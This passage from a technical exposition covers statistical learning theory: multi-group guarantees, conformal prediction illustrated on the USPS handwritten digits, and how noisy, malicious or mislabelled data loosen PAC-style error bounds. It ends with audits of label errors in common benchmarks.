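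The groups may overlap, and the best rule for one may be poor for another, so the learned classifier is often a combination that doesn't belong to the original class of rules. The guarantee is also relative to the best available rule for each group. If that rule misclassifies 40% of a group, a classifier that misclassifies 45% of it satisfies the guarantee with ε = 5%.

The newest general result is in Okoroafor's *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (October 2026). The algorithm plays a repeated game on the training examples. In each round, the learner predicts a label, and an opponent picks a group and a rule. The opponent scores if the example belongs to the group and the rule does better than the learner. The learner randomises its prediction so that the opponent's expected score is never above zero. The opponent follows a strategy that does nearly as well over the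 whole game as the best fixed choice of group and rule. Therefore no rule can have beaten the learner by much on any group.

For a collection of groups of VC dimension d_G and a class of rules of VC dimension d_H, the number of examples needed grows as (d_G + d_H)/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. Under mild conditions, no learner can do better. An earlier method for such classes needed about 1/ε³ examples, a hundred times as many at ε = 1%.

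This ε limits a group's excess error multiplied by its share p of the population, so the excess within the group can be as high as ε/p. Keeping it within five percentage points in every group that makes up at least 2% of the mail requires setting ε to 0.1%. The table shows orders of magnitude for the weighted-sum rules, leaving out constants and most logarithms.

| Groups | Formula | Examples |
|---|---|---|
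| Any group defined by a weighted sum of pixels | (d_G + d_H)/(pε)² | 500 million |
| All combinations of ten yes-or-no attributes | (d_H + ln 1,024)/(pε²) | 5 million |
| The same, with some rule perfect in each group | (d_H + ln 1,024)/(pε) | 260,000 |

In the second row, each image belongs to at most 1,024 groups, few enough for a computer to list. Training then takes about as many examples as it would for a single group that makes up 2% of the mail, so protecting all the other groups requires almost no extra data. But even the smallest number of examples in the table is 36 times the size of the USPS training set.

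Computation is another obstacle. The general algorithm needs a routine that finds the best pair of group and rule. Okoroafor proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient program can always build this routine from separate routines for finding the best group and the best rule. In the second and third rows, a routine that finds the best rule is enough. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) looks for conditions under which the excess error shrinks faster than 1/√n even when no rule is perfect.

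One envelope belongs to many groups, and the reader's error rate can differ between them. The reader may misread 1% of all 7s, 10% of the digits from one town and 30% of those written with a thick pen. A thick 7 from that town belongs to all three groups, and these rates don't determine its chance of being misread. The error rate for thick 7s from that town would be a better guide, but there may be only a handful of examples from which to estimate it. The problem of choosing which group to use is called the *reference class problem*, which the nineteenth-century logician John Venn analysed.

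Vovk, Shafer and Nouretdinov, in *Self-calibrating Probability Forecasting*, had to make this compromise on the USPS digits. They put two images in the same group if their nearest neighbours had the same label, and used each group's label frequencies to give a range for the probability of error. Over all 9,298 digits, the ranges averaged 4.07% to 4.19%, and the error rate was 4.25%. But with only ten groups, a clear 7 and a smudged one got nearly the same probability if the nearest neighbour of each was a 7.

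## Conformal prediction: a confidence value for each example

The Royal Holloway group that criticized PAC bounds proposed conformal prediction as a replacement. A hold-out bound gives an upper limit on the error rate of a finished classifier. With conformal prediction, the user first chooses an error rate, say 1%, and the program then outputs a set of labels for each image. The set usually contains one label for a clear digit and may contain several for an ambiguous one.

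### Trying every label

For each new image, the program tries every possible label in turn. It adds the image, with that label, to the training examples and gives every example in the enlarged collection a *nonconformity score*, which is high if the example looks out of place among the others. Proedrou and colleagues based their score on the nearest-neighbour rule:

score = (distance to the nearest example with the same label) / (distance to the nearest example with a different label).

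Suppose the ink counter has nine training images and must label a new image that has 62 inked pixels. The ink counts are made up, and the scores are calculated from them using the formula.

| Inked pixels | Label | Score if the new image is a 1 | Score if the new image is a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 45 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 51 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| 58 | 1 | 0.18 | 1.75 |
| 80 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
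| 86 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 93 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 110 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 62 | new image | 0.22 | 4.50 |

The *p-value* of a label is the share of the ten examples, including the new image, that score at least as high as the new image. If the new image is labeled 1, four of the ten do, so the p-value is 40%. If it is labeled 0, only the new image itself does, so the p-value is 10%.

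The program predicts the label with the highest p-value, here 1. Its *confidence* is one minus the second-highest p-value, or 90%, and its *credibility* is the highest p-value, 40%. For a chosen error rate ε, the prediction set contains every label with a p-value above ε. With ε = 20% the set is {1}, and with ε = 5% it contains both labels. With nine training images, no p-value can be below 10%, so the program could not rule out any label at 95% confidence. Ruling out a label at 99% confidence takes at least 99 training examples.

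### Why there is no selection cost

The guarantee requires the examples to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. IID examples are always exchangeable. The scoring rule must also treat all examples alike, so that shuffling the examples only shuffles their scores.

Now give the new image its correct label. The n + 1 scores then come in random order, and the new image's score is equally likely to be any one of them. Its p-value is ε or less only if its score is among the highest ε(n + 1), which happens with probability at most ε. Ties can only raise the p-value. Therefore

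Pr[ the prediction set leaves out the correct label ] ≤ ε.

The proof doesn't use a hypothesis class, so the bound has no term for its size. The bound also has no constants, stated or unstated. A learner may use all the training examples, and even the new image, to compute the scores. If it overfits, it overfits the new image in the same way as the training examples. When no scores are tied, the probability of an error is also at least ε − 1/(n + 1), so with thousands of examples the guarantee is almost exact.

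But a valid program can still be useless. Vovk points out that a program could ignore the image, list every label with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise list none, and it would still meet the guarantee, even for each individual input. If a network memorises its training set so thoroughly that every example scores zero, all the p-values are 100% and every set contains all the labels. Where a PAC bound would be loose, a conformal predictor gives large sets. In *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, the standard method covered 94.7% of CIFAR-10 test images at a target of 95%, but its sets contained 5.1 of the ten classes on average.

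### Results on the digits

The USPS digits are easier. At 99% confidence, Proedrou and colleagues' program gave a single label to about 1,902 of the 2,007 test digits (94.77%) and several labels or none to the other 105. When it had to name one label for every digit, it misread 4.29%, the same as the ordinary nearest-neighbour rule. The PAC theorem's limit on the support vector machine's error rate was 170%.

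The 4.29% comes to 86 mistakes. If the sets left out the correct label for 1% of the test digits, as guaranteed, at most about 20 of these mistakes were among the single-label answers. The other 66 or more would then be among the 105 doubtful digits, so someone checking those by hand would catch most of the errors. The guarantee does not apply to the single-label answers alone, but Proedrou and colleagues found that the share that were correct was close to the confidence level and usually above it.

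Gammerman and Vovk tested the error rate more directly by shuffling all 9,298 digits and predicting them one at a time with a nearest-neighbour conformal predictor, which received the correct label after each prediction. At confidence levels of 80%, 95% and 99%, it made 1,873, 470 and 107 errors, compared with the expected 1,860, 465 and 93. All three counts are within one and a half standard deviations of the expected values. In this setting, if the predictor breaks ties at random, its errors are independent and each has probability exactly ε.

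A post office would not need a digit reader if it knew the correct label of every digit, so Gammerman and Vovk also considered a teacher who labels only every tenth digit. The long-run error rate still converges to ε with these fewer labels.

Conformal prediction also has an advantage over Bayesian methods, which give useful confidence values only if their assumptions are roughly right. In a simulation, Gammerman and Vovk set a Bayesian predictor to assume that the weights in a linear formula were about a hundredth of their real size. Its 90% ranges then contained only about 15% of the correct values. A conformal predictor with the same wrong assumption produced wider ranges, but they still contained the correct values as often as promised.

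### A misread 6

The following p-values from Gammerman and Vovk are for two test digits, both of which are 6s.

| Label tried | Clear 6 | Misread 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.32% |
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.38% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1.07% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.67% |
| 4 | 0.07% | 1.43% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.67% |
| 6 | 100% | 0.38% |
| 7 | 0.01% | 0.33% |
| 8 | 0.01% | 0.73% |
| 9 | 0.01% | 0.78% |

The scores are the weights that a support vector machine gives to the training examples. An example's weight is zero unless it is a support vector. With the label 6, the clear 6 fits so well among the other 6s that its weight is zero. This is the lowest possible score, so the p-value for that label is 100%. With any other label, it is one of the strangest examples in the collection, so the program predicts a 6 with a confidence of 99.89%.

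The second digit looks strange under every label. Its highest p-value is 1.43%, for a 4, so about 104 of the 7,292 examples are at least as strange as this digit labelled 4. The second highest is 1.07%, for a 2. The program therefore incorrectly predicts a 4, with a confidence of 98.93% and a credibility of 1.43%.

The confidence is high only because every alternative to 4 is implausible, and the low credibility means that 4 is implausible too. Gammerman and Vovk suggest trusting a prediction if its confidence is close to 100% and its credibility is at least 5%, so this prediction's credibility is too low. Low credibility is rare for genuine digits. Credibility is the highest p-value, which is never below the correct label's p-value, so on average at most 1.43% of images, or about 29 of the 2,007, have a credibility of 1.43% or less.

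At 95% confidence the prediction set for this digit is empty. At 99% it is {2, 4}, which is also wrong. The true label, 6, enters the set only when ε falls below 0.38%, and by then the set contains every digit except 0 and 7.

### What learning theorists replied

*The Computer Journal* published Gammerman and Vovk's article in 2007 with thirteen comments and a reply. The commenters included Chervonenkis and Vapnik, the founders of VC theory. No commenter defended PAC bounds or disputed that some of the tightest exceeded 1 on clean data. But they were a friendly audience, and Chervonenkis and Vapnik belonged to the same Royal Holloway research centre as Gammerman and Vovk.

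Chervonenkis called the approach new and powerful, but the first of his two criticisms was that the article had no theory of how good the ranges were for particular objects. Some could be too wide and others too narrow, with only the average being right. Gammerman and Vovk replied that they had one theoretical result of this kind, which applies only to classification. It shows that a nearest-neighbour version approaches the best possible predictor as the data grow without limit. They thought validity had to be stated as an average, but that a program could have separate guarantees for different types of object, such as men and women.

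Chervonenkis also wanted confidence to be the gap between the two highest p-values. For the misread 6, that gap is only 0.36 percentage points, a much clearer warning than the 98.93% confidence. Gammerman and Vovk answered that confidence and credibility together contain the same information, so the choice of definition was a matter of taste, but a user who looked only at the confidence would still be badly misled.

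David Dowe, of Monash University, objected that if all the p-values were close together, confidence ought to be about one divided by the number of classes. The reply was that p-values are not probabilities and need not add up to one. The p-values for the misread 6, for example, add up to less than 7%. A confidence of 98.93% therefore does not mean that the image has a 98.93% chance of being a 4.

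Philip Long, a learning theorist at Google, argued that much of the method's power came from structure in the data, which a test of randomness does not check for. He gave the example of a linear support vector machine, which cannot learn to tell whether an odd or even number of switches is on. Its prediction sets for that puzzle would still be valid, but most would contain both labels. Gammerman and Vovk agreed that a learner needs randomness between examples and structure within them. They also conceded that finding good scores was still largely an art.

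Vapnik praised the method as a form of *transduction*, which predicts a new example from old ones without first finding a general rule. Gammerman and Vovk linked this to the number of parameters in their guarantee, which has only ε, while theorems about general rules usually have both ε and δ.

### Lucky and unlucky calibration sets

Because the guarantee has only one parameter, it averages over training sets as well as new images. A faster version of the method, called *split* or *inductive* conformal prediction, shows how much this average can hide. The original version has to retrain the classifier for every label of every new image, which would mean 20,070 training runs for the USPS test set. The split version trains once on part of the data, scores the remaining *calibration* examples, and compares each candidate label's score with theirs. The original is usually thought to give smaller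 sets because it doesn't hold back data. *Approximating full conformal prediction* (2026) proposes approximations to the original that need less computation, but their guaranteed coverage is 1 − 2ε instead of 1 − ε.

Suppose many hospitals each calibrate a diagnostic program on 19 patients with ε = 5%. Each program rules out a diagnosis only if its score is higher than all 19 calibration scores. On average, the programs will rule out the correct diagnosis for 5% of new patients. But the probability that none of the 19 calibration patients falls among the most unusual 14.6% is 0.854^19, or about 5%, so about one hospital in twenty will have a program that rules out the correct diagnosis more than 14.6% of the time. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the clinical relevance of the usual guarantee for this reason, and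 recommends a less well-known guarantee that holds for the calibration set actually drawn.

Vovk proved such a guarantee in 2012. With n calibration examples, the program rules out a label if its score is above the k-th highest calibration score, where k is ε(n + 1) rounded down. The program's true miss rate can exceed some value E only if fewer than k calibration scores fall among the most extreme share E of all scores. Each falls there independently with probability E, so

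Pr[ miss rate > E ] ≤ Pr[ fewer than k successes in n tosses with probability E ].

Hoeffding's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set,

miss rate ≤ ε + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

This is a PAC statement with both ε and δ, but it is about a prediction set instead of a single predicted label. In Vovk's spam experiment, with 999 calibration messages, ε = 5% and δ = 5%, the formula gives an upper limit of 8.9% on the error rate, and the exact binomial calculation gives 6.2%. The eight observed error rates ranged from 4.1% to 7.7%, though test sets of 1,000 messages add some noise. A post office that set aside 2,000 digits for calibration could use ε = 0.65% and be 95% sure that its prediction sets would miss at most 1% of future digits.

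Vovk notes how similar this is to the hold-out bound. The binomial calculation is the same, but a hold-out bound uses the number of mistakes the classifier made, while here the user fixes that number in advance and enlarges the sets until they meet it. Neither adds a penalty for selection. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives new proofs of such guarantees for the split version and notes that the original version cannot offer them in general.

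### Coverage for particular inputs

Even the two-parameter guarantee holds only on average over images. Vovk describes both the hold-out estimate and the split conformal predictor as "not example conditional at all". No method can guarantee coverage for each input without assumptions about the data, so recent work tries to come close to that guarantee or to measure how far a method falls short of it.

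According to *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026), most methods either use a better score or give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new one. A better score for blood pressure predictions might divide each error by an estimate of how variable such patients are, so that the ranges widen for unpredictable patients. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) gives weight only to the nearest neighbours and proves a coverage bound at a given input, but only if the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly enough around it.

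To test whether such methods work, *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) trains a second classifier to predict, from the input alone, whether the prediction set will contain the correct label. If coverage were 95% everywhere, no classifier could do better than always guessing 95%. A classifier that does better on fresh examples is therefore evidence that coverage varies, and the size of the improvement gives a lower bound on the variation. In one artificial example, the standard method's coverage differed from its target by an estimated 7.6 percentage points on average. A low estimate is less informative because the second classifier may have missed a pattern.

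*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* asks what one can guarantee without any assumptions. If the average miss rate is at most α, Markov's inequality implies that for at least a share 1 − δ of inputs, the coverage is at least

1 − α/δ.

With α = 1% and δ = 10%, at least 90% of inputs have coverage of 90% or more. With α = 5% and the same δ, the coverage guaranteed for at least 90% of inputs falls to 50%. The bound α/δ on miscoverage has the same form as the bound ε/p on the error within a group, and it is just as loose.

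The guarantee improves if coverage is known to vary little between inputs. For CIFAR-10, the paper's estimate of the variance of coverage is about 0.007, which would raise the guarantee from 50% to about 70%, before allowing for an unlucky calibration set. But nobody can bound the error of that estimate without further assumptions. Each estimate of local coverage also used only a few neighbouring images, about eight if the experiment used the whole collection. With eight neighbours, the estimates would have a variance of about 0.006 even if coverage were exactly 95% everywhere, so most of the measured variation may be noise.

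Gaps in coverage can matter most where data are scarce. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) warns that coverage can be poor for outlying groups, which are often the ones of greatest concern.

### Constants in the theory of randomness

Conformal prediction grew out of work by Andrei Kolmogorov and Per Martin-Löf on what makes a sequence random. Martin-Löf proved that there is a universal test that detects everything any computable test could detect, up to an unstated constant factor. Applying this test to each candidate label would give ideal p-values, but no computer can calculate it, so conformal prediction uses practical substitutes.

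In 2003 Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman used this theory to prove that conformal prediction is universal, meaning that when there are few possible labels, no other method that is valid for IID data can do much better. But their theorem leaves constants unspecified. Kolmogorov guessed that for natural choices of the universal test such constants would be in the hundreds of bits. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, points out that a constant of 100 bits multiplies a p-value by 2^100, or about 10^30, so strictly speaking the theorem cannot have any practical implications.

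Vovk's remedy is to drop the universal test and compare whole classes of prediction methods. Take any method that produces valid p-values for IID data and does not depend on the order of the training examples. For any η between 0 and 1, there is a conformal predictor whose p-value for every wrong label is at most

(2.718 · (K − 1) / η) · G · p^(1−η),

where p is the other method's p-value, K is the number of possible labels, and G is a quantity that averages at most 1 when the data are IID and is therefore rarely large. Every constant is explicit, so one can work out what the theorem promises for digits. Suppose the other method gives a wrong label a p-value of 0.01%. With ten labels, G equal to 1 and the best choice of η, about 0.11, the theorem guarantees a conformal p-value of at most 6.1%, about 600 times as high. At that level, the conformal predictor might be unable to exclude the label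 even at 95% confidence.

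## Mislabelled and ambiguous data

Wrong or ambiguous labels can make PAC bounds much looser. Many of the tightest bounds assume realizability, which fails if no classifier in the class fits all the examples, and a single wrong label can cause that. A conformal predictor's guarantee still holds when some labels are wrong. Like a PAC bound, it concerns the labels people give, so if the people who label the digits keep getting 2% of them wrong, the predictor's sets still contain the label those people give as often as promised.

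### From 7,200 examples to 1.46 million

Take a class of 2^100 classifiers, each of which a computer can store in 100 bits, with ε = 1% and δ = 5%. If some classifier in the class is perfect, the union bound requires

(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε = (69.3 + 3.0) / 0.01 ≈ 7,200 examples.

If none is perfect, the learner can only aim to come within ε of the lowest error in the class, L*. The usual argument makes sure that every classifier's training error is within ε/2 of its true error. The classifier with the fewest training errors is then at most ε worse than the best one. Hoeffding's inequality, applied in both directions to each classifier, limits the probability of failure to 2|H|·e^(−mε²/2), so it is enough to have

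m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2|H|/δ) ≈ 1.46 million examples.

In this case, the agnostic bound requires about 200 times as many examples as the realizable bound. Halving ε doubles the realizable bound and quadruples the agnostic one, because they scale as 1/ε and 1/ε² respectively.

Noisy labels increase the amount of data needed because error counts vary by chance. A perfect classifier makes no errors on any sample, so a single mistake shows that a classifier is imperfect. Suppose instead that the best classifier has a true error of 20% and a worse one 21%. On 7,231 examples they make about 1,446 and 1,519 errors, and each count has a standard deviation of about 34, so the worse classifier will quite often look better by luck. With 2^100 candidates, the gap between the counts has to be about twelve standard deviations before it is unlikely that any worse classifier looks better by luck. This gap grows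 in proportion to the number of examples m, while the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √m, so detecting half the difference in true error takes four times the data.

The same effect raises the error bound of a trained classifier. For a weighted-sum rule with 8-bit weights and no errors on the 7,291 USPS training digits, the union bound with the relative-entropy Chernoff formula gives 18%. The error bound rises to 28% if the rule misreads 4% of the training digits, and to about 37% if it misreads 10%. The gap between the bound and the training error grows from 18 points to 24 and then to 27.

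### Only contested examples count

Hoeffding's inequality is loose when L* is small, as it was for test sets with few errors. A sharper calculation compares each classifier directly with the best one. An example that both get wrong adds one to both error counts, so it can't change which has fewer errors. Only contested examples, which exactly one of the two gets right, affect the comparison.

Let a be the probability that only the worse classifier is wrong, and b the probability that only the best one is. The Chernoff method limits the chance that the worse one has no more training errors than the best to (1 − (√a − √b)²)^m. Here b is at most L* and a is at least b + ε. The worst case is b = L*, and a union bound then gives

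m ≥ ln(|H|/δ) · (√(L* + ε) + √L*)² / ε².

For L* = 0, this is the realizable formula. As L* approaches 50%, it gives 1.45 million examples, almost the same as the agnostic formula. The requirement climbs quickly, and a best error of 1% already takes six times as many examples as a best error of zero.

### Labels flipped at random

The worst case is rather contrived, because it needs a rival classifier that is right exactly where the best one is wrong. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) studies a milder case, in which some rule in the class is correct but each label is independently wrong with probability η, below one half. In its example, a customs official learns to spot smugglers from the results of colleagues' luggage searches. Occasionally a search misses contraband, or finds some that was planted in an innocent person's bag. The official wants to find the correct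 rule, not just to predict the search results.

A rule that is wrong about a share d of travellers disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

If noise flips each label with probability η, the correct rule disagrees with the labels at a rate of η. The gap between its disagreement rate and that of a rule with error ε shrinks from ε to ε(1 − 2η). Using the smaller gap in the agnostic formula multiplies the number of examples needed by 1/(1 − 2η)², which gives 2.28 million for the class of 2^100 rules and 10% noise.

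Angluin and Laird mention that Laird had already replaced their 1/ε² with 1/ε. Counting contested examples shows why this is possible. Outside the region where a bad rule and the correct one differ, wrong labels hurt both equally. Inside it, each label favours the correct rule with probability 1 − η. So a = ε(1 − η) and b = εη, and the requirement becomes

m ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / ( ε · (√(1 − η) − √η)² ).

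The new factor in the denominator is between (1 − 2η)²/2 and (1 − 2η)². With 10% of the labels wrong, 18,100 examples are enough.

| Labels the best rule gets wrong | Examples needed, whatever the cause | Examples needed, if the cause is random flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| 1% | 42,000 | 9,000 |
| 4% | 130,000 | 11,900 |
| 10% | 304,000 | 18,100 |
| 20% | 593,000 | 36,200 |
| 40% | 1.17 million | 358,000 |

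The last column also gives a stronger guarantee. It limits the error against the correct labels to 1%, which implies that the error against the noisy labels is within one percentage point of the best rule's.

The learner needn't know the noise rate, because the lowest rate at which any rule disagrees with the labels is an estimate of it. But finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally hard. Angluin and Laird proved that it is NP-complete even for conjunctions of Boolean variables, though they also found a different, efficient method for learning k-CNF formulas, a family Valiant had studied.

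The assumption that all labels are equally likely to be wrong matters, as a counterexample from Angluin and Laird shows. Their example can be adapted to the travellers. Suppose everyone is a smuggler, but the searches miss 60% of a group that makes up a tenth of travellers and 48% of the rest. The correct rule, "everyone is a smuggler", disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, while the rule that clears the small group disagrees with only 47.2%. With unlimited data, the official would choose the wrong rule, even though fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

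### Labels close to a coin toss

Ambiguous handwriting also makes the noise vary from image to image. *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning* (Massart and Nédélec, 2006) covers this case with a number h, the smallest gap between the two labels' probabilities at any input. If every image is a 7 with probability of at least 75% or at most 25%, then h = 0.5. Flipping labels at random with rate η gives h = 1 − 2η.

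They assume that the class contains the classifier with the Bayes error, and they study the learner that minimises training error. For a class of VC dimension V and n examples, its average excess error over the Bayes error is at most a constant times

(V/(nh)) · (1 + ln(nh²/V)) if h is above √(V/n), and a constant times √(V/n) otherwise.

This rate equals the realizable rate when h = 1 and the agnostic rate when h = 0. The difference again comes from the variance. If a classifier differs from the best one on a share d of inputs, the difference between their error counts has a variance of at most d per example, while its excess error is at least hd. Unless h is small, a classifier that is nearly as good as the best one must therefore agree with it on almost all inputs, so chance has little effect on the difference between their error counts.

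For the weighted-sum rules and a million examples, V/(nh) is 0.05% at h = 0.5, and √(V/n) is 1.6%, leaving out logarithms and the unstated constants. Even at h = 0.5, the best classifier could be wrong 25% of the time, so a high error does not by itself cause the slower √(V/n) rate. Massart and Nédélec trace that rate to inputs whose labels are arbitrarily close to a coin toss. Their condition is strict, since one kind of squiggle that is a 4 half the time and a 9 half the time violates it, however rare the squiggle is.

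### Rates that adapt to the best error

Nobody knows h for real mail, so theorists have also looked for guarantees that depend only on L*, called *optimistic rates*. The agnostic theorem by Mathiasen and colleagues, with its constant of 200 million, is one. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning*, motivate these rates with a class whose best classifier errs once in a trillion examples. No practical sample could distinguish this class from a realizable one, yet an agnostic bound that ignores L* is the same for it as for a class whose best classifier errs a third of the time.

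Their own result, from August 2026, extends optimistic rates to problems with more than two labels, such as reading all ten digits at once. The excess error is at most of the order of

√(L* · d_N / n) + d_DS / n,

apart from logarithms, and for some classes no learner can do better. Two dimensions replace the VC dimension because there are two ways to be wrong. The learner first draws up a short menu of candidate labels for each input, and the DS dimension, d_DS, governs how often the correct label is missing from the menu. It then picks a label from the menu, and the Natarajan dimension, d_N, governs how often it picks badly. The learner does not need to know L*. The proof assistant Lean has checked the main theorems.

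The logarithms alone make the bound vacuous for the digits. The full theorem multiplies d_N by ln³(en), which is about 970 for 7,291 examples. With L* = 4% and a Natarajan dimension of only 257, the first term is above 1 even without its constant.

### Support vectors multiply

A support vector machine keeps every training example that it misclassifies, so with noisy labels the number of support vectors grows with the sample. If they make up a fixed share s of the l examples, the sample compression bound tends to

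s(1 + ln(1/s)) / (1 − s)

as l grows. The sample size has dropped out, so more data can't push the bound any lower. The limit passes 50%, the error of a coin toss, near s = 15%, and it passes 100% near s = 32%.

Steinwart shows in *Sparseness of Support Vector Machines* that, for the standard machine with a Gaussian kernel (a measure of similarity that decreases with distance), the share of training examples that become support vectors tends to twice the Bayes error as the training set grows.

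The proof of the lower half is short. The machine gives each input a score, and training penalises every example whose score falls short of 1 on the correct side. The penalty is 1 for a score of zero and 2 for a score of 1 on the wrong side. Training also gives each of the n examples a weight between 0 and 1/n. The support vectors are the examples with weights above zero. Steinwart showed that the weights add up to at least the average penalty. Since no weight exceeds 1/n, the share of support vectors must also be at least that average. At an input whose rarer label has probability q, the expected penalty is at least 2q, whatever the score. Averaged over all inputs, this is twice the Bayes error.

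If the theorem applies, a Bayes error of about 7.3% gives s = 14.6%, and the compression bound for a two-class problem is then 50%, no better than guessing. For a classifier that reached 7.3% error, a hold-out bound on 2,007 test examples would be a little over 8%. Using the exact number of subsets and the exact power in the compression bound raises the Bayes error at which it reaches 50%, but only to about 11%. The newer bound for stable compression schemes, which removed the logarithm, tends to 2s·ln 4/(1 − 2s) and reaches 50% at a Bayes error of 6.6%, slightly earlier than the old bound.

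The theorem has several conditions:

- The inputs must have a probability density, which rules out any single input that occurs with positive probability. Scanned digits, with 31 shades of grey, violate this formally.
- Some labels must be uncertain without being pure coin tosses, and both classes must occur.
- The regularisation, a setting that keeps the scores smooth, must fade to zero slowly as the sample grows. In practice people tune it on the data they have.

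The result also applies only in the limit of large samples. In small samples, many support vectors are clean examples that lie near the border. With kernels that can't approximate every function, such as the cubic one used on the digits, the fraction of examples that become support vectors is generally more than twice the Bayes error.

Other versions of the machine do worse because they keep more examples. If every label is wrong with probability 1%, the standard machine keeps about 2% of the examples as the training set grows, while a version that squares the penalty keeps nearly all of them. The share this version keeps tends to the probability of drawing an input whose label has any chance of being wrong, which here is 1.

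### Examples chosen to mislead

Random flips are a gentle kind of error. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, analysed the harshest kind, which Valiant had proposed in 1985. With probability β, an adversary who knows the correct rule, the distribution and the state of the learning program replaces an example with anything it likes. Kearns and Li proved that, for practically every class, no learner can guarantee an error below ε unless

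β < ε / (1 + ε).

The number of examples and the computing time make no difference. For 90% accuracy, less than about 10% of the data may be corrupt.

Suppose that 5% of all 7s have one unusual shape, which is either u or w, and that the other shape is not a 7. An adversary controls one example in 21 and uses its examples to label the other shape as a 7. The examples labelled 7 then consist of 19 parts ordinary 7s, one part u and one part w, whichever shape is really a 7. The adversary does the same with the examples of other digits, so the data are identical in both cases. A learner that classifies u and w correctly in one case therefore gets them wrong in the other.

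Choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples works, given enough data, when the corruption rate β is below a quarter of the target error ε. A learner that sees only positive examples can tolerate much less corruption. With a target error of 10%, it can tolerate at most about 0.1% when learning which of 100 switches a rule joins with "and".

### How many labels are wrong

Label errors in real datasets are neither random nor malicious. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used test sets. A program flagged examples whose labels were unlikely according to a trained model's predictions. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a random sample of the flagged examples in the two largest sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.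 The workers overturned 51% of the flagged labels on average, and the ten sets had an average error rate of at least 3.3%. The true rates may well be higher, since nobody checked the examples that the program did not flag.

Later audits of ImageNet suggest that some of its labels are wrong and many of its images are ambiguous. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 validation images with help from AI models. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the images had several valid labels, and 3.8% showed none of the 1,000 classes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) set aside doubtful cases and compared this relabelling with an older one.

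| Test set | Northcutt and colleagues | Guo |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.15% | — |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 0.54% | 0.8% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2.90% | — |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 3.90% | — |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 5.83% | 11.1% or 15.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 5.85% | — |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 10.12% | — |

The two ImageNet figures come from the two relabellings, which agree on only 86% of the images about whether the original label is right. Even at MNIST's label error rate, a training set of 7,291 digits would contain about eleven wrong labels.

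Wrong labels are concentrated among the examples that good classifiers get wrong. Guo examined the 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in a set got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, and only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object.

Tests for language models also contain mislabelled questions. *Jais 3* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a common multiple-choice test, contain errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found wrong or unphysical reference answers to 16 of 99 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) approved only 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored on average 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the verified version. For a test of 2,500 questions,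 Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error due to chance at 2.4 points with 95% confidence.

### Error against the labels and error against the truth

A PAC bound limits how often a classifier disagrees with labels from the same source as its data, and a test score estimates that rate. The classifier's error against the correct labels can differ from this rate by at most the share of wrong labels, because the two counts can differ only on examples whose labels are wrong. If 0.15% of the labels are wrong, as in MNIST, a measured error of 0.50% means an error between 0.35% and 0.65% against the correct labels. If 12% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, a nearest-neighbour rule with a measured error of 20.9% could be wrong on anywhere from about 9% to 33% of the images, and a tighter bound would not narrow that range.

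If a fraction η of the labels in a two-class problem are flipped at random, a classifier with true error d has a measured error of η + d(1 − 2η), which can be solved for d. A measured error of 4.04% with 2% of the labels flipped would mean a true error of 2.1%. But this correction assumes that the classifier has not learned the annotators' mistakes, and large networks do learn them. EVA-02, the most accurate network that Volkov and colleagues tested, scored 91.33% against the original ImageNet labels and 91.38% against the new ones, with images that have no valid class left out. The original labels were wrong for 4,150 of the remaining 48,114 images. The published accuracies imply that EVA-02 reproduced the wrong label for at least a third of those.

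Northcutt and colleagues found that, on mislabelled test examples, larger networks agreed more often than smaller ones with the original labels and less often with the corrected ones. Correcting the labels did not change the models' ranking on ImageNet as it stands. But if the share of mislabelled test examples were six percentage points higher, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. Someone who chose between the two by their error against the original labels, or by a bound on that error, would then pick ResNet-50, the less accurate of the two.

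## When examples are not independent draws from one source

The losses described so far make an error bound higher than it needs to be. If the examples are not IID, the bound can also be too low, because the theorem behind it no longer applies.

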